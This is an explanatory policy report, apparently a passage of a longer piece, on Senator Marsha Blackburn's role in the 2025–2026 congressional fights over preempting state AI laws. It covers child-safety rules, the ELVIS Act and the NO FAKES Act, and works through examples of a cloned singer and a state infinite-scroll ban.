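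Democrats were not inclined to help. Within hours of Scalise's remarks, Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the provision "a poison pill" and wrote, "we will block it." On November 20, Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts urged their colleagues to commit to opposing the NDAA, in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Markey (2025). Republican leaders seem to have made little effort to win Democrats over. On December 1, three days before the text was due, Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet," according to S&P Global (2025).

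The Republican opponents disagreed on what would satisfy them. Hawley told Fox News that he too wanted a single federal standard, and would start by banning chatbots for minors. Johnson doubted that Congress could write a framework he would be comfortable with, and said the country would be better off if Congress "passed a lot fewer laws". A package with enough federal regulation to please Blackburn might therefore have put Johnson off.

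State officials kept up their pressure from the summer. A letter from 280 state lawmakers asked Congress to leave preemption out of the defence bill, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). The California Attorney General's office (2025) also wrote to congressional leaders. Axios expected two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, to be a "tough sell". Sanders may have been easier to persuade than in June, when she had praised Blackburn by name for resisting the moratorium. When Adams later asked about the moratorium's return, Sanders's office said she supported Trump's leadership on AI and looked forward to working with his administration.

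Many others were making Blackburn's arguments by then, though she deserves some credit for making the threat to singers prominent. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a hastily drafted measure could block laws that protect young people online and "safeguard artists and creators from deepfakes". The Washington Examiner reported that lawmakers feared a blanket moratorium would let deepfakes and AI-assisted scams spread unchecked. In their May letter, the attorneys general had already defended state laws that protect people's identities in endorsements and other AI-generated content.

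Reporters treated Blackburn as less central to the December defeat than to the one in July. Fox News called her "the leading player" in stopping Cruz's summer attempt. Neither Axios nor Transformer singled her out in covering the December defeat. Axios pointed to wide opposition among Trump's supporters, state lawmakers, attorneys general and members of Congress. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credited a coalition ranging from child-safety groups to Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. In her January 2026 article for The Daily Signal, *Why America Needs One Rulebook for AI*, Blackburn claimed credit for leading the July fight.

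The exemption she reportedly wanted might have saved the plan without requiring its backers to give up much. If their main targets were new rules for AI developers in New York and California, they could have left Tennessee's protections for singers in place. States had adopted more than 100 AI laws in 2025, mostly on deepfakes, transparency and government use of AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025), and one study found that 69% of them placed no requirements on AI developers. A well-drafted exemption could have kept many of those laws and still given the industry what it cared about most.

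But it would not have won over Rogers, and Democrats who wanted a federal standard first would still have had none. Transformer argued that Scalise and Cruz had made a tactical mistake by opening with preemption and no meaningful federal standard, which united their opponents before bargaining could start. That seems right, and it suggests that Blackburn did have some influence in getting Republican leaders to address children's safety. They had learned from the July defeat that they needed an answer on it and looked for one in November, but they had not found one that she or most of the other opponents could accept.

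## What became of her conditions after the defence bill?

In 2026 Blackburn's main aim shifted from exempting state laws to replacing them with federal ones. The bills she backed would still have left the ELVIS Act in force and let states protect children more strictly than Congress did. None appears to have become law by early December 2026, when she was about to leave the Senate to become governor of Tennessee.

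### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, nine days after Steve Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal state laws by order, so the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) relied on lawsuits and funding. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states that had them would lose some broadband money, much as in Ted Cruz's first summer plan.

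The order also directed two of Trump's advisers to recommend a federal law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Section 8 barred them from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on child safety, data centres or a state's own use of AI.

This gave Blackburn half of what she had reportedly wanted in November, but the list omits likeness laws. The order's opening section calls for a framework in which "copyrights are respected", but copyright protects songs and recordings, and a cloned voice can imitate a singer without copying either. The list ends with "other topics as shall be determined", so the advisers could have added likeness laws.

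Even the protection for child-safety laws was narrow. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* warned that the protection applied only to section 8, and the order's text confirms this. Nothing in the order stopped the task force from suing over a state child-safety law, although such a suit would have been unpopular.

### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

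Blackburn outlined her own bill eight days later and said it would write the president's order into law. According to her office, the bill was endorsed by Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, who had both campaigned against her June deal with Cruz. Evidently they were willing to accept a single national standard if it included enough regulation.

A 291-page draft followed on March 18, 2026. A source told Axios that Blackburn had been working on it with the White House. She now praised Trump for asking Congress to fix a "patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation". Five months earlier she had described the states as standing in the gap. She had already wanted an eventual federal law, but her tone toward the states had changed.

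The draft included KOSA, with its duty of care, and the NO FAKES Act, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Platforms hosting a digital replica would be liable if they knew the person depicted had not authorised it.

She also added much more to the draft. AI developers would have their own duty of care, and training AI on copyrighted works without permission would not count as fair use. The draft would also end Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In December she had proposed only to reform that law.

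The draft would have displaced less state law than the phrase "one federal rulebook" suggests. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the draft expressly spares generally applicable laws, though some parts have their own preemption clauses. The KOSA clause overrides conflicting state laws but lets states give minors greater protection. According to the National Law Review, the bill would preempt state laws on how developers of the most advanced AI manage catastrophic risks, and would "largely" preempt state laws on digital replicas. Blackburn had reportedly fought in November to spare these likeness laws from preemption.

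The treatment of laws protecting children surprised privacy consultant Ariel Fox Johnson. In IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Johnson suggested that lawmakers may have seen how hard it would be to cap state protections when states had been so much more active than Congress.

### The White House framework

Two days after Blackburn's draft, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" but to spare "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children". Both phrases resemble the wording that led to the defeat of the June 2025 exemption.

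The framework exempts fewer state child-safety laws from preemption than the executive order does. A state AI law that keeps minors from using companion chatbots is plainly about child safety, so section 8 of the order exempts it. But the framework exempts generally applicable laws, and this one regulates only chatbots, so Congress could preempt it and still follow the framework. The framework's phrase "particular laws to protect children" might support a broader reading, but it appears as an example of generally applicable laws.

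On voices, the framework says Congress "should consider" a federal law against unauthorised AI replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. It has no specific exemption for state likeness laws. It would also stop states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". A company that sold a voice-cloning app could cite that against the ELVIS Act's clause on tools. Tennessee would answer that the clause punishes the company for its own conduct in distributing the app, which seems the better argument.

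Blackburn and the White House also disagreed about what federal rules should accompany preemption. The framework warns Congress against "open-ended liability" in protecting children and would leave the copyright question to the courts. Her draft included a broad duty of care and settled it in favour of artists. Tech Policy Press argued that the framework broke the order's earlier assurances about children and copyright, which it described as a political concession after two failed attempts at preemption.

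### The June 2026 talks

By June, Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House over preemption of state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported that the administration was offering KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification in exchange. The offer reportedly involved the Senate version of KOSA and only subject-matter preemption.

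These terms were much better than those Republican leaders had considered in November, which included a weaker House version of KOSA and nothing for singers. But how much state law this kind of preemption would override depends on which subjects Congress chooses. If the package included the NO FAKES Act, digital replicas would be one of those subjects, and the ELVIS Act's survival would depend on the preemption clause in NO FAKES.

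Some reports said that the preemption would last three years, but that term seems to come from a different proposal, a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call covered it on June 4 in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, begins with rules for developers of the most advanced AI, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. News of the two proposals came out within a week of each other, which probably explains the confusion.

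### What would happen to a cloned singer?

The NO FAKES Act made the most progress in the Senate. Chris Coons introduced a revised version in May 2026 with Blackburn and 14 other senators, and the 16 sponsors were evenly split between the parties. The Judiciary Committee approved it on June 18, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026).

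Suppose somebody clones a Nashville singer's voice and uploads a fake single to a streaming service. Under a bare moratorium like the one in summer 2025, the singer would have a fair chance of using the ELVIS Act against the uploader and a smaller chance of using it against the maker of the cloning app. If she lost, she would have no federal law to turn to.

An unconditional exemption would remove that doubt and let her use the ELVIS Act as she can today, but it would not help a singer in a state with no such law.

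Under the NO FAKES Act, she would gain a federal right and probably keep her Tennessee one. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would preempt state causes of action (grounds for suing) over digital replicas "in an expressive work", which would include a song. But it exempts causes of action that existed on January 2, 2025, both for replicas and for products that can make them. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect before that date, in July 2024. Byte Back (2026), a law firm blog, concludes that it would likely survive, and Holland & Knight (2026), another firm, cites it as an example of a law the bill spares.

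The federal right would also let the singer recover at least $5,000 per fake work from an individual, or $25,000 from most companies, without proving that she had lost money. Under Tennessee law, she recovers her actual losses and the uploader's profits, which may be close to nothing if few people heard the song. The federal right would also let her demand that the streaming service take the song down.

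Singers outside Tennessee might do less well. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* describes the bill as preempting "future state laws" on digital replicas, but the cut-off date is well in the past. If a state had copied the ELVIS Act word for word in 2026, its singers would lose the right to sue under it over a fake song, though perhaps not over a fake advertisement, which may not be an expressive work. State laws on sexually explicit and election-related replicas would survive whatever their date. Some cut-off is reasonable because companies have had longer to adapt to older laws, but this one strongly favours Tennessee.

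### What would happen to a strict child-safety law?

A state ban on infinite scroll for everyone under 16 would be stricter than KOSA, which would require platforms only to take reasonable care over such features.

A bare moratorium might block the ban, depending on whether a social media feed counts as an automated decision system. If the moratorium did block it, children in that state would lose the ban and get no federal duty of care in exchange. An exemption for child-safety laws would save the ban. But if the exemption came with a burden test like the one in the June 2025 deal, a platform could argue in court that the ban burdened its algorithms too much.

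Under the KOSA clause in Blackburn's draft, the ban should survive because it gives minors greater protection, and a platform could obey both laws by turning the feature off for them. A state law that excused platforms from further responsibility once they had completed a safety checklist would be more likely to be preempted, since it would conflict with the federal duty. Chatbot laws are harder to predict because the draft deals with chatbots separately from KOSA, so KOSA's clause might not protect a state law that went further.

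Blackburn's bills would therefore let states protect children more strongly than the federal rules did. They would mostly prevent new state laws from going beyond the federal rules on voices and likenesses, with an exception for states that had acted early.

### Objections to the package

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, objected to putting so much into one bill. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, Omaar called it a "mood board" of old grievances against large technology companies. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn argued that Congress had more momentum than ever to act after court verdicts against social media companies in California and New Mexico. Her office also stressed that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act were bipartisan bills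 she had introduced before.

Bundling made some sense for Blackburn, because supporters of preemption would have to vote for KOSA to get what they wanted. But each addition brought new opponents. An AI company that could accept the ELVIS Act might still fight hard over copyright, and almost anyone running a website with user comments would worry about losing Section 230. The package reported in June was much smaller, so her side may have partly accepted Omaar's point.

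Stan reported that free-speech groups objected to the June offer too. Critics of KOSA worry that a platform with a legal duty to prevent harm to minors will remove lawful posts about topics like suicide or eating disorders, because removing them is safer than defending them in court. Age verification could also make adults identify themselves before reading legal material. Blackburn's side can reply that the duty concerns "the design and use of features" and not what people post. This reply works well for infinite scroll but less well for recommendation algorithms, whose harm depends largely on what they recommend.

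Others wanted all the federal rules to be a floor that states could exceed. Blackburn's draft largely did this for children's safety. For likenesses, the argument for a ceiling is that a song or film reaches every state at once, and Byte Back notes that the same AI-generated voice recording may be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. But Tennessee could pass the ELVIS Act in 2024 only because Congress had not already imposed a ceiling. A fixed federal rule may also become outdated, because voice-cloning technology changes every few months.

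### Where things stood in December 2026

Cruz again did much to stop her. In the summer of 2026 he told Trump in the Oval Office that the wider package could not realistically pass the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on a Politico report. The House, however, had passed its own children's online safety package by mid-July, according to Miller's *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* (2026).

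On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He said it might apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated videos that Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and was aimed at online scams. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

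Cruz had a point about satire, though perhaps a smaller one than he suggested. The bill excludes satire and parody, so The Onion would probably win a lawsuit. But a platform protects itself by taking a video down once it receives a valid complaint. To get it restored, the poster must send a counter-notice with a notarised signature, and the platform must then wait at least 14 days, by which time a political joke may have lost its relevance. Anyone who knowingly files a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, which should deter some abuse.

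Meanwhile Cruz was working on a different bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would override state AI laws, require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks, and let the government block unsafe releases, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarised a Reuters report. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a "rocky road ahead".

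The reported terms include no rule or exemption for child-safety or likeness laws. If the bill preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk, it would not affect the ELVIS Act, but broader preemption would pose the same threat to Tennessee as in November 2025. Klobuchar sponsors the NO FAKES Act, so she has a reason to care how far the preemption extends.

Congress does not appear to have passed any part of Blackburn's package by early December 2026, and there is no sign that she introduced the whole package as a bill. The NO FAKES Act will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

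Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee in November with 45.5% of the vote to Democrat Jerri Green's 43%, according to Skinner (2026) in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*. Motycka reported in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* that she is likely to resign her Senate seat moments before her inauguration on January 16. As governor she could sign new state protections for singers, but the NO FAKES Act would override many of them if it later passed with its present cut-off date.
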